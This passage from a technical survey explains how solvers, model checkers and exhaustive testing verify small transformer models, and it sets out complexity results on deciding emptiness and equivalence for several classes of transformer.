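| Token | A variable with one possible value per symbol |
| Head that copies | A chain of conditions: copy from the closest position if it matches, otherwise try the next closest, and if none matches, read the start marker |
| Head that counts | A sum with a 1 for every matching position |
| Lookup table | One implication per row, such as "if a = 2 and b = 5, then c = 1" |
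| Classifier | A weighted sum for each label, and comparisons that find the largest |

The chain of conditions includes the tie rule because it lists positions in order of distance. Unlike the relaxation of the step function, the formula has no gap at a tie. It can still get large, because a head compares every position with every other, and a lookup table that reads three variables with eight values each needs 512 implications.

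The classifier's weights remain real numbers after extraction, and the formula has to reproduce them precisely. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) traced one program in which the winning label scored 13.77100 and the runner-up 13.76628. Rounding both scores to two decimals would produce a tie.

The recall program that Friedman and colleagues trained on alternating letters and digits contains a head small enough to encode by hand. Let the input be t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, t₅, where t₁, t₃ and t₅ are letters. The first head has already stored at each position the token before it. At position 5, the second head looks for the closest position whose stored token equals t₅. Positions 3 and 5 store digits, so they can't match a letter. Position 4 stores t₃ and position 2 stores t₁, which gives the output

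y = t₄ if t₅ = t₃; otherwise t₂ if t₅ = t₁; otherwise the start marker

Suppose the property is that if the last letter is the same as the first, the output is the digit that followed the first letter. The solver then looks for an input with

t₅ = t₁ and y ≠ t₂

It finds the sequence a, 1, a, 2, a, for which the head returns 2. Whether this is an error depends on the task. If a letter always has the same digit after it, the sequence isn't a legal input, and the user has to add that condition:

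if t₁ = t₃, then t₂ = t₄

Now there is no solution. If t₅ = t₃, the output is t₄, which equals t₂ because t₁ = t₃. If t₅ ≠ t₃, the output is t₂. With four letters and four digits, there are 1,024 sequences of this form before the extra condition is applied, but the proof needs only these two cases and would be the same with a thousand letters.

This formula covers only sequences of length five. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) avoid writing a new formula for every length by connecting programs in C-RASP, a small language related to transformers, to Lustre, a language for programs that process a stream step by step. Model checkers already exist for Lustre.

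### Failures that sampled tests missed

Lee and colleagues used an existing framework, TransformerProgramVerification, to check Transformer Programs trained on nine tasks. The framework rebuilds each discrete model from its weights and translates it into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. For each input length, Z3 searches for a sequence on which the model violates the task's specification. The framework then runs the extracted Python program on that sequence. If the program's output is correct, the framework excludes the sequence and searches again, up to twenty times.

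This replay catches false counterexamples but not false proofs. When Z3 finds no solution, the result holds for the program only if the formula describes the program and the task correctly. For example, the framework's property for frequency ranking does not check the order of equally frequent values, so proving it would not show that the program does the whole task correctly.

The baseline experiments consisted of 2,160 training runs, with 48 model sizes and five random seeds for each task. Lee and colleagues then changed the training data or the model size for several tasks. The table shows the best selected model before and after these changes. Sequence accuracy is the percentage of test inputs for which every part of the answer is correct.

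| Task | Required output | Before | After | Failure of the later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | How often each value occurs | 100.00 | 100.00 | None with up to seven values |
| Sorting | The values in ascending order | 100.00 | 100.00 | None with up to six values |
| Reversal | The values in reverse order | 99.79 | 99.79 | 3, 1, 3 gives 3, 3, 3 |
| Dyck 1 | Whether each prefix of a bracket string is balanced, unfinished or invalid | 98.60 | 98.60 | A string of 15 brackets |
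| Dyck 2 | The same with two kinds of bracket | 95.75 | 96.50 | A string of 15 brackets |
| Double histogram | How many distinct values occur as often as this one | 97.45 | 100.00 | None with up to seven values |
| Frequency ranking | The distinct values, most frequent first | 16.45 | 57.60 | 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 gives 4, 1, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1 |
| Addition | The digits of a sum | 2.73 | 76.30 | 19 + 22 gives 31 |
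| Addition with hints | The same, with letters marking the digits | 39.66 | 84.22 | 9 + 99 gives 107 |

For some tasks, the test data changed along with the training data, so the two accuracy columns are not directly comparable. Earlier work on these models reported token accuracy, the share of individual output symbols that are correct, which on the hard tasks is far higher than the share of outputs that are entirely correct. The baseline for addition had 75.12 per cent token accuracy but got fewer than 3 per cent of the sums right.

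The baseline histogram program had a perfect score on its sampled test set, but the check found an input on which it fails. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, the program outputs 6 at every position instead of 7. In the extracted code, an attention head counts all seven copies correctly, but the classifier can only output the labels 1 to 6 because no training example required a 7.

Lee and colleagues then ran another baseline model of the same size on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values over six symbols. It failed on 42 of them, consisting of all 6 sequences with seven copies of one value and 36 of the 216 sequences in which some value occurs six times. The missing label can't explain those 36, since 6 was among the available answers. A test on 2,000 sequences drawn uniformly at random from this domain would miss all 42 failures about 78 per cent of the time.

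Lee and colleagues added examples with high counts to the training data and retrained the model with five random seeds. They then ran all 335,922 sequences through each new model, without using the solver, and every answer was correct.

Sorting was harder to repair. With ordinary training, the five models failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding examples with high counts, in the proportion that had worked for histogram, raised the average to about 48. About 30 exploratory retraining runs produced one model without failures, which was trained on a broader mixture of examples. The same mixture gave between 1 and 68 failures for the other four seeds, so a user would have to check each trained model separately.

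### What the solver cost

For the double histogram task, the selected program has a total of 96 attention heads and lookup tables across four layers. Lee and colleagues count the start marker in the input length, so length seven means six values. Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to prove the program correct at that length. At length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 sequences of that length and found no failures.

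There are 46,656 sequences of length seven, so the solver spent about 0.13 seconds per sequence. Running the program on every sequence would have been slower only if each run took more than that. Adding one more value multiplies the number of sequences by six, and it multiplied the solver's time by at least 4.9. The solver therefore gained little on this program from the structure that made the recall example so easy. Lee and colleagues warn that one program and one encoding do not establish how running times grow in general.

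Finding a counterexample can take much less work than proving that none exists, because one bad input is enough. The framework confirmed that a Dyck 2 program fails on strings of 15 brackets, of which there are about a billion. But the program failed on roughly one test string in 24, so random testing would also have found an error quickly. For a deeper Dyck 2 program, the solver reached its time limit, and an ordinary test found the failure.

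### When the soft model is accurate and the program is not

Transformer Programs train with soft choices and end with hard ones. Properties that an existing softmax verifier proves for the soft version may not hold for the hard one, because the two can behave very differently. At epoch 71 of training, the soft version of an addition model in the same study had a sequence accuracy of 90.50 per cent, but the program extracted from that checkpoint got the answer digits right for 14.16 per cent of 5,000 examples.

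The soft score is slightly stricter, since it also requires the right filler symbols after the answer. It is still the higher of the two, so the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. If both figures held for the same inputs, the two models would give different outputs on at least 76 per cent of them.

The loss arises because a soft head can read a weighted mixture of several variables, and later layers learn to use that mixture, but extraction keeps only one of the variables. The earlier transfer bound does not cover this change.

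More training does not always help. The same addition run ended at 56.12 per cent after 500 epochs, well below its soft peak. For double histogram, the soft models from all five seeds exceeded 99.89 per cent, but their final programs scored between 32.01 and 100 per cent. A verifier should therefore check the discrete model that someone will run.

### Circuits with sparsemax attention

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) starts from a more ordinary transformer and uses a solver to check circuits. A circuit is what remains of a trained model when researchers keep only the connections needed for one behaviour and set the others to zero. The solver checks a property of the circuit's choice between a few tokens, such as whether it closes a quotation with a single or a double quote mark.

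Affine layers, comparisons, max and piecewise-linear activations translate exactly into a formula. Softmax, layer normalization and GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, are harder to translate. Somani replaces GELU with LeakyReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, and layer normalization with a new operation that uses thresholds to limit the sums of the positive and negative entries. Somani also replaces softmax with sparsemax, as *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) had already done for exact robustness verification.

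Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

with τ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For the scores (2.4, 0.5, 1.8) from the running example, τ is 1.6 and the weights are (0.8, 0, 0.2). With the values (10, −50, 12), the output is 10.4. Like hard attention, sparsemax ignores the −50 completely, but it has no jump at a tie. If the winning score exceeds every other by at least 1, sparsemax puts all the weight on the winner and agrees exactly with hard attention.

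For a fixed set of positions with positive weight, the weights are linear in the scores. The attention layer also multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and these products remain nonlinear. Somani names them as the main obstacle to larger models and suggests hard selection as one possible way to avoid them.

The direct experiments use a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, quote closing and bracket matching, with 128 possible inputs each. For both circuits, the solver proved that the decision matches a reference program and ignores irrelevant tokens, and that every connection in the circuit is necessary for the task. Running all 128 inputs would also settle these claims, as Somani acknowledges for the match with the reference program. Enumerating the inputs is not enough for a fourth property, which requires the decision to stay the same under every small real-valued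 change to the circuit's final vector.

Somani also trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with these operations. Sparsemax alone raised the loss on held-out web text from 3.134 to 3.197, and all the replacements together raised it to 3.330. The model trained stably, but direct verification at that size was intractable.

### What a proof about a surrogate establishes

For circuits that a solver can't encode, Somani trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to make the same decisions. The solver then compares the surrogate with a short symbolic program that is supposed to explain the circuit. A conclusion about the original model requires three links, all on the same finite set of inputs:

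- the circuit makes the same decision as the full model
- the surrogate makes the same decision as the circuit
- the symbolic program makes the same decision as the surrogate

The solver proves only the last link. The other two come from running the models, so the conclusion about the original model is weaker if those runs cover only a sample of the inputs. Even with all three links, the symbolic program may fail on inputs outside the set. The proof also does not show that the model reaches its decisions by the steps the symbolic program describes.

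A symbolic program for bracket counting passed this check. For quote tracking, a candidate program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token sequence (exclamation mark, double quote, exclamation mark) for which the circuit and the program produced different quote marks. No program in the limited family that Somani searched was equivalent to the circuit.

When the input set is small enough to check the second link completely, the surrogate isn't needed to show that the symbolic program matches the circuit. Running the circuit on every input gives all its decisions, which can be compared directly with the program's. When running every input is impossible, the surrogate could save work, but its agreement with the circuit is then unproven. The addition checkpoint at epoch 71 is an example of such a link failing badly.

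A later version of the paper reaches GPT-2 size by changing the model. Somani replaces an attention head with a symbolic rule that selects positions directly, removes layer normalization, and retrains the new head's value and output weights. For a given prompt, the rule fixes the selection and each activation has a known sign, so exact arithmetic gives the circuit's decision without search. Checking the resulting quote circuit on 1,280 prompts, including its robustness to continuous changes, took about 67 seconds. The result does not apply to the original GPT-2. It also provides no evidence about other prompts, because Somani used the same 1,280 to construct the model.

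*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that use neural network verifiers to extract circuits. These circuits provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

### Logic gate networks

A SAT solver is enough to check a logic gate network, in which each neuron is one of the 16 possible logic gates with two binary inputs, such as AND or XOR. The wiring is random and stays fixed, while training selects the gate for each neuron. During training, each neuron is a softmax mixture of gates, as in a Transformer Program, and the final network keeps one gate per neuron.

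Each gate becomes a few short conditions. For example, c = NAND(a, b), which is false only when a and b are both true, becomes

(a or c) and (b or c) and (not a, or not b, or not c)

The logic gate network ends in an argmax that picks the class whose block of output gates has the most ones. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encodes this step without using numbers. It adds a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of gates that moves all the ones in a block to the front. If one block sorts to 1, 1, 0 and another to 1, 0, 0, the first has at least as many ones because it has a 1 wherever the second does. As printed, the paper's formula gives a tie to the class with the higher index, so it is exact only for a network that breaks ties the same way.

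Kresse and colleagues check properties of pairs of inputs. For fairness, two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity must get the same prediction whenever the network's confidence in its prediction for the first person exceeds a threshold. The formula contains two copies of the network, and the solver looks for a pair that violates the condition. This check covers the whole input space, while the robustness checks for classifiers cover only the neighbourhood of a test example.

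The experiments covered networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on five tabular datasets. They used the SAT solver Kissat and repeated the query to find the lowest safe threshold. With 300 gates per layer on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, each fairness query took under ten seconds. On German Credit, which has more features, verification exceeded the eight-hour limit for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

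Enlarging the output layer increased the solving time substantially, while adding gates to the earlier layers increased it only a little. This suggests that counting and comparing the class scores is harder for the solver than following the gates.

### Proofs that exploit how a model works

Enumeration treats the model as a black box. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an analysis of how a model computes its answer to cover many inputs with one calculation. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single softmax attention head, to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

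The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. When a number increases by 1, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 relative to the others. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shortened proof considers only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one more. This is enough because each number in the sequence adds its own term to the difference between a wrong answer's score and the right answer's. Replacing the remaining numbers with copies of whichever one most favours the wrong answer can therefore only shift the difference towards the wrong answer. If the right answer still scores higher, it also does so for the original sequence. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose the three numbers, and the proof assumes the least favourable order.

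A second proof uses more of the analysis, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the number being read. The table compares the guaranteed accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 | 2⁴⁷ |
| At most three distinct numbers | 95.31 | 2²⁵ |
| More of the analysis | 70.2 | 2²¹ |

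The first shortcut needs about four million times fewer operations than enumeration and loses less than five points of accuracy. The next one is much looser because the description omits small irregularities in the weights. The proof must assume these irregularities combine in the most harmful way, even though they rarely do. Gross and colleagues regard this accumulation as the main difficulty for larger models. Hard attention would remove one source of it, since positions that are not selected contribute nothing to the output.

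These proofs guarantee an average over all inputs. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent does not identify the inputs on which the model might fail, so it can't replace a proof that every answer is correct.

Researchers later extended the approach to modular addition and to networks that learn the multiplication table of a group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation of such a network gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. People still have to write each proof by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck for larger models.

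### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by what they can prove and by the cases that the studies report.

| Method | Property | Inputs | Size reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running every input | Any condition on the output | Short token sequences | 335,922 sequences | Proportional to the number of inputs |
| SMT, Transformer Program | Any condition on the output | Tokens, fixed length | 96 components, six values | About 100 minutes |
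| SMT, sparsemax circuit | A choice between a few tokens | Tokens, plus small changes to an internal vector | About 8,000 parameters | Intractable at GPT-2 size |
| SAT, logic gate network | Agreement on pairs of inputs | Binary features | Three layers of 300 gates | Seconds to over eight hours |
| Compact proof | Average accuracy | Tokens, fixed length | One layer, one head | 2²⁵ operations, plus human analysis |
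| Bound propagation | Linear conditions on the output | Continuous boxes | TinyBERT, four layers | About 4 to 281 seconds per radius |

For a discrete model with up to a few million possible inputs, the obvious first choice is to run the model on every input. This avoids encoding errors because it needs no encoding, and it tests the program that people will use. In the double histogram case, it also finished, while the solver did not.

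A solver is worth trying when there are too many inputs to run them all, or when the property involves pairs of inputs or continuous changes. It is most likely to succeed when a few cases cover most inputs, as in the recall example. The results on Transformer Programs do not yet include a proof for a domain too large to enumerate.

Bound propagation handles larger networks and continuous inputs, but it often can't determine whether a property holds. For example, Rezazadeh and Davoodi's softmax rule is exact only for the score intervals it is given, so loose intervals can still prevent a proof. On token sequences, a box that covers the possible token embeddings also includes points that correspond to no token.

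Bounds can still simplify a solver's problem. Before running the solver, the user can make a quick pass to find which values each variable can take, then delete every condition that can never hold. In the recall example, knowing that positions 3 and 5 store digits removed two comparisons, and a head with only one candidate left reduces to a plain copy.

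## Properties over inputs of any length

A proof that a sorting program is correct on lists of six values does not cover lists of seven. This is because a computation graph has separate nodes for every position, and an SMT formula has separate variables for every token, so the user has to fix the number of positions before verification starts. Repeating the proof for each length up to some maximum still leaves infinitely many lengths unchecked.

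Proofs for fixed input lengths may be enough for a Transformer Program. It stores position as one of k values, so its inputs have a maximum length and a finite number of proofs covers them all. Other transformers get position information from a formula that works at any length, or from masking, which for example lets each position read only earlier ones. The same weights can then process strings of any length.

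### Emptiness, inclusion and equivalence

Theorists treat such a transformer as a recognizer, which accepts a string if a number computed at the last position is positive. The strings it accepts form its language. Most properties then come down to three questions:

- Emptiness: does the model accept no string at all?
- Inclusion: does model B accept every string that model A accepts?
- Equivalence: do the two models accept exactly the same strings?

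Emptiness is the most basic of these properties. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a model that should accept an input only if every key has a suitable value after it. The property fails if the model accepts a string in which some key has no such value. If a transformer can detect these strings, combining it with the original model gives a new model whose language is empty exactly when the property holds.

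### Unique hard attention and large counters

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique hard attention, which covers leftmost hard attention and its mirror image, rightmost hard attention. The weights are exact fractions, and masking is the only source of information about position. For this class, emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input, here the model's description.

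The problem is decidable because each attention head copies one vector instead of averaging several, so the vectors in each layer come from a finite set, however long the string is. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate the model into a formula of linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula may be exponentially longer than the model's description. Checking whether any string satisfies a formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, which gives the exponential bound on memory.

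To show that the problem really is this hard, they construct small models that accept only very long strings. Take strings of the form

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

At each #, a head selects the closest earlier #, and later layers check that the binary number has gone up by 1. The shortest passing string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, the model is only slightly larger, but the shortest passing string has about 23 million symbols.

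If the numbers restart from zero after reaching their maximum, the string forms a table in which each number marks a column and each pass through the numbers is a row. A head can find the cell in the same column of the previous row by scoring earlier positions on how many bits of the column number match. The rightmost tie rule selects the most recent full match. The model can therefore compare each row with the one before, which is enough to check a computation if each row holds the memory contents at one step. With 8-bit column numbers, a row has 256 cells and can hold a 256-bit counter. If the counter increases by 1 in each row, the shortest accepted string has about 10⁷⁷ rows.

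The difficulty of checking emptiness depends on the tie rule. If heads see only earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost one, emptiness is in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that leftmost heads are weaker because, unlike rightmost heads, they can't always read the position just before their own. It also shows that leftmost heads recognize the same languages as softmax attention with fixed precision, the same masking and no position encodings. This result doesn't cover how large the models have to be, so the NEXP bound does not automatically carry over to softmax. The closest-match rule in Transformer Programs becomes the harder rightmost rule if heads see only earlier positions.

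### Averaging makes the problem undecidable

A head that averages over all positions can compute what share of the symbols are a's, and this share can take infinitely many values as strings get longer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, use such shares to multiply. Suppose a string has three a's, two b's and an end marker, six symbols in all. The first layer computes the share of a's, 3/6. The next layer places this number at every a and 0 everywhere else, and averages again:

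(3 × 3/6) / 6 = 9/36

This is the square of the number of a's, divided by 36. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker, so the model can check that

9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0

which means that the counts x = 3 and y = 2 solve x² − 2y² = 1.

The construction works for any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, and the model's language is empty exactly when the equation has no solution in natural numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, as the resolution of Hilbert's tenth problem showed. Emptiness is therefore undecidable for these transformers, even with only two attention layers and no masking or position encodings. All attention scores in the construction are equal, and softmax and averaging hard attention both give equal scores equal weights, so the result covers both. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*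 (2026), the case of a single softmax layer is still open.

The construction needs more precision as strings get longer, because the smallest nonzero result is 1/36 for six symbols but 1/1,000,000 for a thousand. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that this restriction makes emptiness (whether a model accepts no strings) decidable. Any sufficiently long string contains a piece that can be removed without changing the model's answer, so a model that accepts any string at all accepts one of at most exponential length.

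That limit doesn't contradict the string with 10⁷⁷ rows, because the heads in this analysis can attend to all positions and do not break ties by position. The table lists the results for each class.

| Attention | Information about position | Arithmetic | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard, leftmost | Heads see only earlier positions | Exact fractions | In NEXP |
| Unique hard, rightmost | Heads see only earlier positions | Exact fractions | EXPSPACE-complete |
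| Softmax or averaging hard | Encodings that repeat periodically | Fixed number of bits | In NEXP |
| Averaging hard | Any encodings | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Averaging hard | Encodings that contain the position and the sum of all positions so far | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Softmax or averaging hard, two layers | None | Precision grows with the length | Undecidable |

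A problem is NEXP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP. The hardness proof uses averaging hard attention, and the paper leaves open whether the result also holds for softmax attention.

### What a worst-case result means for a trained model

These results concern whole classes of models, including models that theorists build by hand to be difficult. Undecidability means that no program can stop with the right answer for every model in the class, but a particular model may still be easy to verify. For instance, a softmax transformer whose last layer always outputs −1 accepts nothing, although it belongs to an undecidable class. Sound methods that sometimes return "unknown" are also still possible.

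The EXPSPACE result depends on models that contain large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact models. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, which may be easier to verify.

A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice. If a model has a maximum input length, trying every input would answer any question about it, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that emptiness is in NP when input length is limited and the limit's value counts toward the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete for averaging hard attention with sufficiently rich position encodings.

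### From C-RASP to Lustre

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues published the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which gives every input position either a truth value or a whole number. The main operation, #V, counts the positions where V is true, up to and including the current one. Rules can add, subtract and compare these counts. Counting corresponds to attention that spreads its weight over many positions, so C-RASP models softmax transformers more closely than it models hard selection.

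Four rules recognize balanced brackets:

O = #open and C = #close

V = (O < C)

D = (#V = 0) and (O = C)

V is true wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. The program accepts if D is true at the last position, which requires equal counts and no earlier violation. It rejects the string)( even though the counts are equal at the end:

| Symbol | O | C | V | #V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
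| ( | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| ) | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| ) | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| ( | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

In Lustre, every variable is a stream with one value per step. The expression pre(K) gives the previous value of K, and an arrow separates a stream's first value from the formula for all later ones. The count #V becomes a running total K:

N = if V then 1 else 0

K = N → pre(K) + N

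The same equations apply at every step, so the translation is the same size for strings of any length. Lustre streams never end, so Jiang and colleagues add one symbol to mark the end of the string and another to fill the steps after it.

The inclusion check runs two programs on the same stream and requires that, at the end marker, either the first has rejected the string or the second has accepted it. Checks for equivalence and for whether a program accepts every string work similarly. Kind2, a model checker built on SMT solvers, then tries to prove that the requirement holds at every step of every stream. If it finds a violation, it returns a stream that translates back into a counterexample string.

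A proof for all lengths needs induction, which shows that the property holds at the first step and that reading one more symbol never breaks it. Suppose the property is that the bracket program never accepts a string that starts with a closing bracket. Induction on this statement alone fails because the solver can start the induction step from values that no real string produces. For example, the statement allows a string that starts with a closing bracket to have O = 2, C = 1 and #V = 0, and reading another closing bracket would then make D true.

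The proof works with the stronger statement that if the string starts with a closing bracket, then #V is at least 1. This is true after the first symbol, and #V never decreases, so D stays false. Finding such a statement, called an invariant, is the difficult part of the proof.

For some programs, the search for an invariant may never succeed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general. A false property always has a finite counterexample, which a search through strings of increasing length will eventually find, so the checker can run forever only on true properties.

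### Benchmarks and running times

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 18 languages. In one task, the tool received a C-RASP program and looked for a smaller one that accepts the same language. A local search proposed candidates, Kind2 checked each for equivalence, and every counterexample became a new test for the search. This succeeded for 15 languages within a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows some of the results.

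| Language | Rounds | Search (seconds) | Kind2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-length strings of a's | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Some a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
| Strings in which a, b and c occur in this order | 21 | 91.3 | 46.4 |

Kind2 took about two to four seconds per round on all 15 languages. One of the three failures was a longer, twelve-letter version of the last language in the table.

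The other task was to find a program that fits labelled examples and accepts only strings allowed by a partial specification. This succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages, with Kind2 taking 6 to 48 seconds in total. The reported results do not show whether the failures came from the search or the verification. All these programs are very small, typically with about a dozen short rules.

Kind2 only compares one program with another, so its proofs cannot reveal a mistake in the program that serves as the specification. The paper describes its majority language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. Similarly, the program for strings that contain an a looks for a b instead. Both may be printing errors.

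### The same approach for hard selection

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) uses a related language, B-RASP, which matches masked hard attention. All its values are true or false. A rightmost head returns the value V from the closest earlier position where a condition S holds. Lustre can express this as a variable that keeps its value until the condition holds again:

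M = false → if pre(S) then pre(V) else pre(M)

A second variable can record whether S has ever held, in case the head needs a default value. Since every variable is true or false, the program has finitely many states, and a model checker could in principle decide any question about emptiness, inclusion or equivalence.

The program needs more memory when a head compares k bits at the current position with k bits at earlier ones, because it must store a separate value for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. The column numbers in the EXPSPACE proof rely on this growth. A head that matches a single variable with eight possible values requires only eight stored values, so small models might be manageable. Jiang and colleagues did not try this translation. They consider B-RASP a poor model of real transformers because it can express languages that transformers do not learn efficiently.

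### Proofs about programs and proofs about networks

A proof about a C-RASP program does not apply to a network trained on the same task. Jiang and colleagues' tool found a program for one language and proved it equivalent to the specification in 139 seconds. The language consists of strings of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's, where any block may be empty. A transformer trained on this language reached 66.4 per cent accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols and 49.9 per cent on strings of 101 to 150. The transformer was perfect on short strings in the majority language, but its accuracy fell to 97.7 per cent on the longest ones.

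C-RASP helps predict what transformers can learn. In the experiments of *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers remained accurate on strings much longer than those in training if a C-RASP program existed for the language, and failed otherwise. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee for this, but the guarantee does not certify any particular network. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that it assumes an idealized learning procedure and concerns what happens as training lengths keep growing.

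No algorithm can compute, for every pair of C-RASP programs, a length up to which testing all strings is enough to show whether the programs agree on every string. Running those tests would then decide equivalence, which is impossible. For a restricted version of C-RASP that corresponds to finite precision, such a bound exists, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that it is exponential.

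A proof can also apply directly to a network's weights. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) verifies a two-layer transformer that recognizes balanced brackets of any length, but the transformer's designers chose its weights by hand. Jiang and colleagues know of no practical way to extract an equivalent C-RASP program from a trained softmax transformer. Transformer Programs avoid this problem because a proof about their extracted Python code also holds for the discrete network, up to its maximum input length.
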